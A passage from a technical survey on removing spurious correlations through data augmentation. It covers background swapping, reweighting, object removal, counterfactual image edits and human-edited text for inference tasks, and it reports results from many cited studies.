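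Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, analysed this problem for fully generated images. For example, balancing the Waterbirds training set at 3,498 images per group would take 3,442 generated waterbirds on land and no generated landbirds on land. Every generated image with a land background would then show a waterbird, while 98% of the real ones would show a landbird. If a model can distinguish generated images from real ones, training on this balanced set would not discourage it from using the background.

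Adding generated images provably can't remove this bias, whatever the mixture, as long as the two sources differ. The real images are still in the training set and are as biased as before, so the background still predicts the label among them.

Qraitem and colleagues solve this by training the network on the two sources separately, first on a balanced set of generated images, where neither the background nor the source predicts the label, and then on real images only. On a set of faces in which age was a misleading cue for gender, training in two stages beat two ways of mixing the sources by over 10% when the cue held for 95% of the training images. The second stage can teach the bias again, so they recommend combining that stage with a method that gives more weight to the rare groups.

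## Swapping in content from other examples

With resampling, the trainer must choose which examples supply the new content, and that choice determines whether the edit breaks the link between background and label.

### Where the replacement comes from

Let $b$ be the original background, $y$ the label and $\tilde b$ the replacement. The trainer draws

$$\tilde b \sim P(b \mid s),$$

the distribution of backgrounds among training examples that share some property $s$ with the original image.

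If the replacement background is drawn conditional on $s$ and $s$ is the label, it comes from the same class, so the link between background and label survives. The swap then breaks only links within a class, such as one between gulls in particular and beaches. If the background is drawn unconditionally, it is independent of the label.

The trainer can also draw replacements only from examples with similar surroundings, for instance by replacing the lower half of a scene with the lower half of a photograph whose upper half looks similar. Like ideal inpainting, this breaks only the part of the link that the surroundings don't predict. An open horizon usually has water below it, so most swaps in such scenes replace water with water.

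The training counts for Waterbirds give the following shares of birds on water after each kind of swap.

| Source of the new background | Waterbirds on water | Landbirds on water |
|---|---|---|
| No swap | 95% | 5% |
| An image of the same class | 95% | 5% |
| Any training image | 26% | 26% |
| A class chosen at random, then an image from it | 50% | 50% |

Xiao and colleagues measured what networks learn from such swaps by training a ResNet-50 on each version of ImageNet-9 and testing it on all the others. In the last column of the table, tiles of background cover the object. Guessing would give 11.1% accuracy there.

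| Trained on | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Mixed-Next | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 48.8% | 40.5% |
| Mixed-Same | 75.0% | 74.4% | 51.4% | 45.4% | 41.6% |
| Mixed-Rand | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | 71.1% | 14.6% |
| Mixed-Next | 52.3% | 48.5% | 53.3% | 78.1% | 8.2% |

Training on same-class swaps did not reduce reliance on the background. The resulting network's accuracy fell 23 points from Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand, compared with 20 for the network trained on the original photographs. Training on random-class swaps removed this drop. That network still scored a few points above chance on background-only images, possibly because the size of the tiled area reveals the size of the object.

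Mixed-Next training taught the network a false link between background and label, because every background came from the next class in the list. The network could learn to predict the class before the one the background suggested. It did well on test images that used the same pairing and scored below chance on images of backgrounds alone.

Random-class training also reduced accuracy on the original photographs by 13 points. Most of that loss probably comes from training on cut-and-pasted images, because same-class training, which keeps the background informative, reduced accuracy by 11 points.

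Some backgrounds are far more misleading than a typical random one. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made an ordinarily trained network predict the background's class. A single insect background did this for as many as 52% of the non-insect objects. Random swaps seldom pair an object with its most misleading background, so they protect less well against someone who chooses backgrounds deliberately.

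In *ForAug*, Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025) compared how different sources of backgrounds affect ordinary test accuracy. They cut the object out of each training image, inpainted the hole, and pasted the object at a random position on a background from the same image, the same class or any class. A small vision transformer trained on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, reached 69.9% with same-image backgrounds, 75.5% with same-class backgrounds and 77.5% with backgrounds from any class. On the full ImageNet, same-class backgrounds gave 80.7% and backgrounds from any class gave 81.4%.

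They note that drawing backgrounds from all classes changes how often each object appears with each background but not the overall mix of backgrounds, whereas generated backgrounds change both. Part of the gain may come from variety, since 200 classes offer about 200 times as many backgrounds as one.

### AutoBackSwap

Swapping backgrounds requires a mask for every image, but most datasets don't have them. Roder and Schweighofer developed AutoBackSwap, a three-step method, to produce rough masks from a small amount of labelling.

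1. **Detect the foreground.** A small network divides each image into a 16-by-16 grid and scores how likely each cell is to contain the bird. To train it, one person marked the cells in 287 images, which took just over four hours. A strict threshold then selects the cells to cut out as bird, so that little of the old background comes with them. A looser threshold selects the cells to delete from the background, so that little of the bird stays behind.
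2. **Fill the hole.** A generative adversarial network called AOT-GAN inpaints the deleted cells, which gives a complete background without a bird.
3. **Recombine.** At each training step, the program rotates, resizes and shifts a bird, then pastes it onto a randomly drawn background. The picture keeps the bird's label.

The classifier trains with the ordinary loss on recombined images only. Excluding the original images matters because, in the two-pixel example, augmentation removed all the weight from the tint only when every training image had a swapped background.

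The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. For the last column, Roder and Schweighofer removed all 240 birds on mismatched backgrounds from the training set.

| Training | With mismatched birds | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Ordinary, with heavy augmentation | 74.3% | 15.9% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced groups | 90.7% | 15.1% |
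| Chang and colleagues' fills | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 92.2% |

Removing the mismatched birds barely affected AutoBackSwap, because it creates new mismatched combinations throughout training. Its advantage held when the classifier was a vision transformer. AutoBackSwap scored 90.8% and 89.8%, while Chang and colleagues' method fell to 78.5% and 45.5%. However, none of the methods was retuned for the new architecture.

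Waterbirds is a favourable test for AutoBackSwap. The Waterbirds test images are also birds pasted onto scenes, so they resemble the method's training images more closely than ordinary photographs would.

On Spawrious, a set of generated dog pictures, AutoBackSwap had higher worst-group accuracy than Chang and colleagues' method on four of six tasks. On the easiest task it scored 88.9%, about the same as ordinary training. On generated pictures of vehicles it scored 87.2%, compared with 9.5% for ordinary training. Precise masks raised AutoBackSwap's score to 90.1%.

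### Which choices matter

Roder and Schweighofer compared three ways of choosing the background. The first was to pick land or water with equal probability and then a matching scene, which requires a label for every background. The second, their standard method, was to pick one of the two bird classes at random and then a background from that class. The third was to sample from all backgrounds at once.

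| Draw | With mismatched birds | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Land or water, equally often | 93.8% | 92.2% |
| Either bird class, equally often | 93.0% | 92.2% |
| Any background | 93.1% | 91.7% |

The differences are about as large as the variation between runs. This makes sense, because in all three cases the background is drawn without regard to the bird's class, so it can't predict the label. The three cases differ only in how often water appears. The comparison didn't include drawing backgrounds from images of the bird's own class, which would have kept the background predictive of the label.

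The choice of fill also had little effect. Generated and simple fills differed by two points, and even constant grey and random noise did only slightly worse than scrambled pixels or the image's average colour. But in Chang and colleagues' experiments, the fill made a large difference when it replaced the object.

AutoBackSwap leaves a hole in the background where the original bird was, then pastes birds of both classes onto that background. Even an obvious grey patch therefore doesn't predict the label, and the new bird may cover part of it. But when an edit deletes the bird and changes the label, a model can use the hole to predict the new label.

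Removing the original object does matter. Nauen and colleagues first pasted objects onto unedited training images, which left two objects in the picture but a label for only one. Switching to inpainted backgrounds raised ImageNet accuracy from 43.0% to 68.7%.

Masks that are too large are safer than masks that are too small. When Roder and Schweighofer trained the detector on labels that marked a cell as bird if it contained even one pixel of bird, the classifier's worst-group accuracy fell only slightly. It fell sharply when they marked only cells completely filled by the bird. Nauen and colleagues found the same pattern when they expanded and shrank their masks. Cutting off parts of the object that the model needs does more harm than including a thin rim of the old background.

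### Reweighting whole examples

A trainer can also remove the correlation between background and label without editing any images, by giving more weight to the examples that contradict it. With $n_g$ training images in group $g$, the simplest method is to weight each image by $1/n_g$. One waterbird on land then counts as much as 62 landbirds on land, and the background no longer predicts the label in the weighted data. Drawing rare examples more often has the same effect on average.

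Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), the method that Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, adjusts the weights during training to reduce the loss on whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_f \max_g \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x), y) \mid g\big].$$

Neither method helps when the rare groups are empty, because a model that uses only the background then has a low loss on both remaining groups. This explains why Group DRO fell from 82.2% to 27.6% and retraining the last layer on balanced groups fell from 90.7% to 15.1%.

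Even when rare examples exist, reweighting reuses the same few images, such as the 56 waterbirds on land. Swapping can combine all 1,113 waterbirds in the training set with 3,554 land backgrounds to give nearly four million different images.

In the dog-picture tasks, reweighting is enough when some training images of every breed share a background. In three of the tasks, a tenth of each breed's training images have a background common to all the breeds. Reweighting with Group DRO scored 80.1% on the hardest of these, close to AutoBackSwap's 81.4%, and beat it on the easiest, 91.9% to 88.9%. In the other three tasks, the breeds have no shared background, and Group DRO did worse than ordinary training on all of them.

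Reweighting needs no mask, so it can work against a cue that can't be cut out of the picture, such as a colour cast over the whole image, provided the trainer knows which examples have it. AutoBackSwap can't remove a spurious cue that is part of the object.

### Mixing without a mask

Several common augmentations combine training images without distinguishing the object from the background. Mixup averages two images and their labels. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to the area each image covers.

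Combining mixup, CutMix and random colour changes generally lowered worst-group accuracy, although Roder and Schweighofer had expected it to help. On Waterbirds without mismatched birds, worst-group accuracy fell from 33.4% to 15.9%. With those birds included, the difference was too small to mean much. Worst-group accuracy also fell on all six dog tasks, in one case from 71.7% to 25.9%. Validation accuracy on Waterbirds stayed about the same, so the networks had still learned the task.

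The augmentations seem to have strengthened the bias towards backgrounds. CutMix is a plausible cause. A rectangle of open sea from a photograph of a gull counts towards the label "waterbird" even if it contains no part of the gull, which directly rewards the network for associating sea with waterbirds. But nobody tested the three augmentations separately, so one of the others could be the cause.

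### Keeping the useful part of a background

Random swaps also remove reliable information, such as the habitat in the wildlife photographs used by Gao and colleagues. Their same-species swaps keep the habitat, so an elephant might appear at a different waterhole in the savanna but not in a Guatemalan forest.

They applied the same idea to recordings of birdsong by pasting calls only onto recordings from the same region, which preserved clues such as the sound of local insects. The scores below are for cameras and microphones that were not in the training data. Each score is a measure of accuracy averaged over species, so rare species count as much as common ones.

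| Source of the new background | Wildlife cameras | Bird recordings |
|---|---|---|
| No swap | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| Any camera or region | 34.7 | 33.7 |
| Same species or region | 36.5 | 37.8 |

Swapping without matching produces most of the gain on the cameras, and matching adds another 1.8 points. With CLIP, a large model already trained on images and captions, matched swaps raised the camera score only from 43.5 to 45.5. The smaller gain suggests that CLIP's extensive earlier training had made it robust in some of the same ways.

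These results seem to contradict Nauen and colleagues, who found that backgrounds from all classes worked better than backgrounds from the same class. The tasks differ in how much the model needs the background. Animals in camera photographs are often blurred or partly hidden, so the habitat can help identify them when the image of the animal is unclear, while most ImageNet photographs show their object clearly. Restricting which backgrounds can be swapped in also reduces variety. If only one camera recorded a species, the matched swap never places that species at another location.

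Designing a targeted edit takes masks and knowledge of the subject, and later methods try to do without them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces*, split each image into waves and separated the strength of each wave (its amplitude) from its position (its phase). They replaced the amplitudes $A_1$ of a training image with a mixture

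$$\hat A = (1-\lambda)A_1 + \lambda A_2,$$

where $A_2$ comes from an image taken elsewhere, and kept the original phases. They then blended in some of the second image's pixels. Their score on new wildlife cameras was 3.0 points above the best general-purpose method, and they also report beating augmentations designed for each dataset. The method uses unlabelled images from the new locations, which gives it information that the earlier experiments did not have.

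This edit instead protects mainly against reliance on colour and texture, because amplitudes carry much of that information. Phases carry most of an image's layout, so apart from the effect of the pixel blending, a model can still recognise a location by the arrangement of its trees. *D-GAP* (2025) refines the approach by using the model's gradients to find the frequencies to which the model is most sensitive, then using them to guide the mixing.

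### Random textures and realistic scenes

The most direct comparisons between random and realistic backgrounds come from robot learning. A robot policy is a model that turns camera images into movements, and researchers often train one on recordings of a person guiding the robot through a task. Changing the wall behind the robot doesn't change the correct movement, so the edit preserves the label.

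In *Green Screen Augmentation Enables Scene Generalisation in Robotic Manipulation*, Teoh, Patidar and colleagues (2024) recorded eight tasks in front of a green screen. They replaced the green with random textures or generated pictures of kitchens and living rooms, using the same masks and number of images for both. They then tested the robot in three unfamiliar rooms. In *RoboEngine*, Yuan, Joshi and colleagues (2025) used automatic masks instead of a green screen and tested two tasks in six new scenes. Their success rates average results for grasping the object and finishing the task.

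| New background in training | Teoh and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 15.6% |
| Random textures | 91% | 48.4% |
| Photographs from ImageNet | – | 44.5% |
| Generated scenes | 77% | 43.0% |
| Generated scenes that fit the robot and objects | – | 60.9% |

Random textures did better than ordinary generated scenes in both experiments. Teoh and colleagues attribute this to the textures' greater variety of colours and patterns, and a further test on two of the tasks supports this explanation. The success rate was 48% without new backgrounds, 65% with plain colours, 66% with smooth computer-generated noise and 87% with the varied textures. Generated kitchens have a lot in common, and training doesn't teach the policy to ignore features that never change.

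The last row of the table shows that realism can help when it makes the training images more like the scenes where the robot will work. Yuan and colleagues used a generator that accounts for the outlines of the robot and objects so that they fit physically into the new scene. The robot finished the harder task in 43.7% of attempts when trained with these scenes and 25.0% when trained with random textures. But the experiment was small. If there were 16 attempts, as the percentages suggest, the difference is three successes.

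A newer comparison makes the value of realism less certain. In *Augmentron*, Tandon, Doriwala and colleagues (2026) compared policies trained with RoboEngine's backgrounds to policies trained with crude noise outside the robot and task objects, across three tasks. With unfamiliar objects on the table, the policies trained with RoboEngine's backgrounds succeeded 53.3% of the time and those trained with noise 52.0%. On an unfamiliar steel surface, the policies trained with noise did better, at 48.0% against 41.3%.

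Their own method generates each scene once and renders it from every camera's viewpoint, so the room stays the same over time and across cameras. It scored 66.0% and 60.7% in the same two tests, but it used 50% more training data than the other methods. In a comparison with equal amounts of data, replacing half the real recordings with edited ones raised success with unfamiliar objects from 18.0% to 45.3%.

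More variety does not always help. In *Real2Render2Real* (2025), a wider range of backgrounds and table textures reduced one policy's success rate at putting a mug on a coffee maker from 73.3% to 35.3%, in a test with few trials. In *Attention from Action, for Action* (2026), random backgrounds had mixed effects with 100 demonstrations per task but improved results on all three tasks with 1,000. Learning to separate objects from complicated textures probably takes more data, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the mug experiment also used 1,000 demonstrations.

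### Edges, scale and lighting

A pasted object usually looks slightly wrong, which matters most when the flaw helps predict the answer. In object detection, where the model has to find objects as well as name them, a sharp edge reveals the position of every pasted object. *Cut, Paste and Learn* (2017) reports that such edges substantially reduced detectors' accuracy on real images. The remedy was to create several versions of each scene that differed only in how the objects' edges blended into the background. This taught the detector to ignore the edges and raised average precision by 8 points over unblended pasting.

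In classification, the edges left by pasting appear in every class, so they reveal little about the label. Nauen and colleagues gained only 0.1 points on ImageNet by softening them. But a network trained only on pasted images may still do badly on ordinary photographs. Nauen and colleagues raised accuracy from 68.7% to 81.2% by mixing the original images back in and increasing their share as training went on. Mixing in originals is riskier when the aim is to remove a strong spurious cue, because they bring back the link between background and label.

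An object's size can itself be a cue to its class. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects against black backgrounds and then showed it pictures with the object covered. The network still identified the class 23% of the time, apparently from the size and shape of the covered area. Swapping backgrounds without resizing the objects leaves this cue in place. Resizing them at random weakens it, but may make objects unrealistically large or small for their new backgrounds.

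Implausible combinations may also be harmful in themselves. *On the Importance of Visual Context for Data Augmentation in Scene Understanding* (2018) found that pasting objects at random places did not improve detection. Unsuitable surroundings, mismatched lighting and blending flaws could all have contributed, and the experiment could not fully separate their effects.

Lighting can carry information about the old background into the new picture. A gull photographed over the sea still has glare from the water on its feathers after it is pasted into a forest. If most waterbirds have that glare, it remains a cue for the label whichever background is chosen. *Semantically-Guided Domain Randomization for Industrial Object Detection in Low-Image-Budget Regimes* (2026) describes image harmonisation as a possible remedy but does not test it. In harmonisation, a trained model adapts the object's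 colours to its new surroundings. If backgrounds are drawn at random, this would make the lighting on the bird depend on the new scene instead of the old one, and so weaken its link to the label.

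## Editing one object, attribute or phrase

Many spurious cues are single objects. Photographs of hummingbirds, for example, often include the feeder that attracted the bird. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 30% of ImageNet's hummingbird photographs show all or part of a feeder, and that four classifiers predicted "hummingbird" for pictures of a feeder with no bird. The paper identifies 322 cues of this kind in 233 of ImageNet's thousand classes.

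Noise and blur do little to stop a model from using a feeder to recognise hummingbirds, because any amount that leaves the bird recognisable leaves the feeder recognisable too. Swapping the background removes the feeder along with everything else around the bird. A narrower edit deletes only the feeder, and similar edits change one attribute of a face or one phrase in a sentence. Training on these edits protects only against reliance on the feature they change. In the linear model, deleting an object penalised a single direction, so the trained model could still recognise hummingbirds by the flowers beside them.

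### Removing an object

*Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (Shetty, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) used object removal to study how much models depend on context in classification and in segmentation, where a model labels every pixel. Cars usually stand next to sidewalks, so a segmentation model can treat a car as evidence of a sidewalk. If an editor deletes the car and fills the hole, the sidewalk's pixels keep their label, and training on the edited picture teaches the model to find the sidewalk without the car. The pixels that showed the car must be relabeled or left out of the loss.

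Removal often leaves a trace, such as an unusually smooth patch. If the trace predicts the label, it becomes a new cue, which is why SPIRE balanced its grey boxes across labels. With a consistency loss, a trace can cancel the protection even if it doesn't predict the label. Let a linear model give the feeder a weight of $\beta$ and the trace a weight of $\gamma$. Removing the feeder changes the output by $\gamma - \beta$, so the penalty is

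$$(\gamma - \beta)^2.$$

No original photograph contains the trace, so the ordinary loss doesn't constrain $\gamma$. Training can therefore reduce the penalty to zero by setting $\gamma = \beta$. A smooth patch then has the same effect on the model's output as a feeder, and the model still uses the feeder as before.

One remedy is to create the same trace without removing a feeder, for instance by running the removal tool on an empty patch of background. If half of the training pairs are of this kind, the penalty becomes

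$$\tfrac12(\gamma-\beta)^2 + \tfrac12\gamma^2.$$

The model's best choice is now $\gamma = \beta/2$, which still leaves a penalty of $\beta^2/4$. Using the feeder is therefore penalized again, and the trainer can weight this penalty more heavily by increasing $\lambda$.

### Edits that flip a classifier

To remove an object, someone first has to identify it as a cue. A counterfactual explainer instead searches for a small edit to an image that changes a trained classifier's prediction. Without restrictions, the search tends to find adversarial noise that means nothing to a person, so newer explainers also require the edited image to resemble real ones.

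Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, used such edits as training data. For an image $x$ and a target label $\tilde y$, they searched for the edited image $x'$ that minimises

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2 + c_1\,\ell(x',\tilde y) - c_2\,\hat q(x',\tilde y) + c_3\lVert x'-x\rVert_0.$$

The first term keeps the change small, and the second pushes the classifier's prediction towards the target label. The third favours images that are likely under $\hat q$, an estimate of how images of the target class are distributed. The last term limits the number of values that change.

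They then trained a new network on the edited images with the target labels, and tested it on unedited images with the true labels. The edits are so faint that the paper magnifies them forty times to make them visible, and to a person many of the training examples look like waterbirds labeled "landbird".

Such training can work because the faint changes carry information about the target class. Sadiku and colleagues say they chose the target labels at random so that only the added changes, and not an image's original content, would predict its label. But their formal definition requires the target to differ from the true label, so with only two classes the target must be the other class. It is therefore unclear what the original bird and background contributed.

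On Waterbirds, training on the edits gave a worst-group accuracy of 76.1%, compared with 65.0% for the same network after ordinary training. The gain is given as 12% in the paper's text but is 11.1 points in its table. Average accuracy fell by one point. Training on adversarial noise in the same way gave worst-group accuracies of 56.6% and 61.7%, so the extra requirements on the edits helped.

The gain looks smaller beside other results on the same benchmark. Roder and Schweighofer reached 74.9% with ordinary training and 93.0% by swapping backgrounds. Sadiku and colleagues did not compare their method with any designed to protect rare groups. They also tested their method on pictures of large dogs, mostly outdoors, and small dogs, mostly indoors, but claim an improvement over ordinary training only for Waterbirds.

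### A teacher who sorts the edits

An edit that flips a biased classifier's prediction may have changed the true feature or only a spurious cue. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, a three-step method, adds a teacher to tell these cases apart. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested it on several tasks, including recognising smiling faces. For that task, they added a watermark to every photograph, and in 98% of the training images it was bold on smiling faces and faint on the others.

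1. **Edit.** An explainer changes each image until the biased model changes its answer.
2. **Sort.** The teacher looks at the result. If the person has started to smile, the edit changed the true feature. If only the watermark has become bolder, the edit changed the cue.
3. **Retrain.** The images in which only the cue changed go into the training set with their original labels, and the model trains further.

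The explainer finds whatever the model relies on, so nobody has to know in advance that the watermark matters. The method discards edits that change the smile. A model that relies on the watermark rarely changes its prediction unless the watermark changes, so an edit that also changes the mouth usually produces a smiling face with a bold watermark, and the training set already has plenty of those.

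Delzer and Bender used small, heavily biased training sets, most with only eight training images in each rare group. All the methods started from the same biased network. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four combinations of label and cue. The "direction penalty" discourages the network from responding to the cue's direction in its internal features.

| Task and cue | Biased network | Last layer retrained | Group DRO | Direction penalty | Teacher-sorted edits |
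|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile, watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair, sex | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Tumour, hospital | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Tumour, hospital (one rare group) | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicle, size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

Teacher-sorted edits ranked first in six of the study's nine tests. But in the tumour task with one rare group, they left average accuracy unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

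The comparison may favor the method, because its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a second network trained on balanced data. The other methods received correct group labels but had no such teacher. In most tasks, retraining the last layer also used only 32 images, and the biased network usually already classified all of them correctly.

### Edits that change too much

The teacher can only sort the counterfactuals that the explainer produces, and these often change several things at once. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for a classifier that detects blond hair in photographs of faces. In the training data, blond hair is correlated with being female and wearing makeup. An explainer that moves straight towards the classifier's decision boundary changes hair colour, sex and makeup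 together. The teacher has to discard these images because the hair changed, so the model doesn't learn from them to ignore sex.

Their alternative represents an image as a combination of separate directions, moves it along one of them, and generates a new picture from the result. They measured how much of the remaining error, averaged over groups, disappeared after retraining. On the hair task, their edits removed 35.5%. The strongest earlier explainer removed 23.4% in a single run, and one that mixes attributes removed 5.0%, with large variation between runs. On a simpler task with artificial squares, the strongest earlier explainer removed 90.6%, compared with 77.0% for their edits.

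Separate directions also reduce the number of judgments the teacher has to make, because one verdict can cover every edit along a direction. On the squares, one verdict per direction worked as well as judging each image. On the faces, it reduced the improvement from 32.7% to 20.9%, because the directions were less cleanly separated and a single verdict covered a mixture of edits.

If the cue has a known direction, a trainer could also delete that direction from the model's features. Bender and colleagues tried this with a linear classifier on top of a large pretrained model. Deleting the direction removed 22.6% of the error on the hair task, while training on edited images removed 70.6%. They attribute the gap to the pretrained model encoding the same concept in several directions. An edited image can change all of them at once.

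Even an edit along a single direction can change most of a picture. In a task that involved telling freight railway cars from passenger cars, Bender and colleagues found that a direction named "tracks" made the classifier favour "freight car". Moving along it often rearranged the whole scene, and many edited pictures contained no car. Since the edited pictures kept their original labels, some training pictures may have shown an empty track labelled "passenger car". Accuracy averaged over groups still rose from 96.4% to 97.2%, but the test set had only 45 pictures with tracks.

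They checked that each finished picture had changed the classifier's answer and that the intended feature had moved. In a task with two types of boat, one direction appeared to flip the classifier's answer for 309 images before the pictures were generated, but only 4 passed the check. The check doesn't detect other changes in the picture, so a person still has to look for them.

### Sentences that people edit

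Text is easier to edit because a person can change one word and leave the rest alone. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had people edit text just enough to change its correct label. One of their tasks was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither.

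Models can often predict the label from the hypothesis alone. For example, a hypothesis containing "not" is more likely to be labeled a contradiction. Some edits changed only the premise, so the same hypothesis appeared with different labels and no longer revealed the label. A network given only hypotheses scored 69% after training on ordinary data, but 44% when Kaushik and colleagues retrained it on a mixture of original and edited pairs.

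The next table shows accuracy for models that read both sentences.

| Training pairs | Original test pairs | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 originals | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| 3,300 with edited premises | 50.6% | 66.3% | 50.1% |
| 3,300 with edited hypotheses | 71.9% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| 8,300, originals and both kinds of edit | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 8,300 originals | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
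| 500,000 originals | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

With a training set of 8,300 pairs, mixing edited pairs with originals raised accuracy on edited premises by 20 points and lowered it on original pairs by about 4. Even training on 500,000 original pairs gave lower accuracy on edited premises than the mixture did. Part of the mixture's advantage may be familiarity, since the same procedure produced the edits in the training and test sets.

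Editing only one of the two sentences gave uneven results. Training on edited premises alone gave 50.1% accuracy on edited hypotheses, worse than training on half as many originals. Each hypothesis in that training set appears with two labels, apparently the two it did not originally have. A model would therefore learn to give the hypothesis less weight, and perhaps even to treat it as evidence against its original label, which would explain the low accuracy on original pairs.

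### Valid features that nobody edits

Edits to one word can teach a model to ignore the other words, just as edits to a bird's bill alone can teach it to ignore the feet. In an example from Joshi and He, the premise describes a woman beside her two children, who are sharing a pizza, and the hypothesis says that the two children are eating something. An editor can make the hypothesis false by changing either the verb or the number of children. If editors change only the verb, the model learns to ignore the number.

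Their linear analysis uses a label of $\pm1$ and three features: the verb, the number and a spurious cue. Each feature has a mean of $+\mu$ for one label and $-\mu$ for the other, with unit variance. The squared mean $\mu^2$ is $m$ for the verb, $1-m$ for the number and 1 for the cue, so the verb and number together carry as much information as the cue. The model fits the label by least squares with unlimited data.

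1. **No edits.** All three features predict the label, and each gets a weight of $\mu/3$.
2. **Edits to the verb and the number.** Each edited copy has the opposite label but the same cue. The cue now has the same average for both labels, so its weight is zero. The verb and the number each get $\mu/2$, the best weights for a model that ignores the cue.
3. **Edits to the verb only.** The number now behaves exactly like the cue. It stays the same when the label changes, so its weight is also zero. The verb gets $\mu/(1+m)$.

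The weights and accuracies below are for a verb and a number that are equally informative.

| Training data | Verb | Number | Cue | Accuracy, uninformative cue | Accuracy, reversed cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 76% | 50% |
| Verb and number edited | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 | 84% | 84% |
| Verb edited | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 76% | 76% |

If the verb carries only a quarter of the valid signal, training on verb edits gives 69% accuracy, worse than training without edits when the cue is uninformative. The two methods break even when the verb carries half of the signal. Joshi and He's published proof puts this point at 77%, but it omits the covariance between the edited and unedited valid features. When the cue is reversed, even narrow edits help, because ordinary training does no better than guessing.

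To see whether real edits have this effect, Joshi and He sorted Kaushik and colleagues' inference edits by type. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on 700 original examples and 700 edits of one type, and compared the resulting model with one fine-tuned on 1,400 original examples. The table shows averages over five random subsets of the data.

| Edits in training | Tested on word swaps | Insertions | Phrase swaps | Numbers | Negation | Deletions |
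|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 71.4% | 73.8% | 69.1% | 66.8% | 63.6% |
| Word swaps | 81.8% | 74.0% | 74.9% | 72.4% | 68.8% | 67.0% |
| Insertions | 71.1% | 79.0% | 71.7% | 68.2% | 57.8% | 68.8% |
| Phrase swaps | 77.2% | 76.6% | 75.4% | 70.8% | 67.3% | 70.4% |

Insertions fit the theory best. Training on them improved accuracy on insertions and deletions but reduced it on the other four types, most of all on negation. Training on word swaps or phrase swaps improved accuracy on every type, probably because these broad categories cover many different features. In the paper's main experiment, which used a single subset, training on word swaps did worse than training on unedited data on five of the six types, so the harm from word swaps depends on the sample. Training on insertions caused harm in both experiments.

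Mixing in more ordinary examples largely removes the problem. When edits made up a tenth of 7,000 examples, training on one type of edit still improved accuracy most on that type, but accuracy on the other types stayed close to that of a model trained without edits. The model can still learn from the unedited examples that the neglected features are useful.

### Edits compared with more ordinary data

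An alternative to editing examples is to collect more unedited ones. Huang, Liu and Bowman found in 2020 that the edited inference data did not improve generalisation to other datasets compared with unedited data. On MNLI, a separate inference dataset, Joshi and He found that edited data helped with fewer than about 2,000 training examples, but unedited data did better beyond that. With all the available edits, RoBERTa scored 70.0%, compared with 73.8% for the same amount of unedited data. BERT, an older model trained on less text, scored 60.2% with edited data and 59.7% with unedited data.

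The likely reason is that the edits lack variety. When Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples and increased the number of edit types, accuracy on MNLI rose. New ordinary examples keep introducing new valid features, while further edits mostly repeat the same kinds of change. Edits aren't clearly more cost-effective either. They cite one study of question answering in which edits were worthwhile only if they were much cheaper than new examples, and another that found the two cost about the same.

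### Leaving a feature alone on purpose

A trainer can also take advantage of models giving less weight to unedited features. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, consider a bank that wants to tell rejected applicants what they could change to get a loan. Applicants can't change their age, so the model should depend less on age and more on things they can change, like debt.

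One method generates counterfactuals during training, such as a version of a rejected applicant that the model would approve. It pairs each one with a real approved applicant, copies the counterfactual's age into the real example, and trains the model to score the real example higher. The two never differ in age, so the model has to distinguish them by other features.

Altmeyer and colleagues proved that this lowers a linear classifier's sensitivity to the protected feature relative to the other features, provided the features are normally distributed and vary independently within each class. In experiments with neural networks, median sensitivity to protected features fell on eight of nine datasets. On a census dataset it fell from 0.74 to 0.48, but on one of the credit datasets it rose from 0.16 to 0.71. The proof doesn't cover nonlinear models, so a trainer needs to measure the effect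 in each case.

### Side effects of rewriting

In a label-changing edit, anything that changes along with the label becomes evidence for the label, whether or not the editor intended it. Inserting "not" is often the quickest way to turn an entailment into a contradiction. Joshi and He found that hypotheses with a negation word were contradictions even more often in the edited data than in the original.

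Models trained on the edits relied more on negation as a result. On MNLI examples that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, their accuracy was 55.7%, compared with 63.3% for models trained on the same amount of unedited data. In another test, where every hypothesis ended with the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true", accuracy was 49.6% after training on the edits and 57.5% after training on unedited data.

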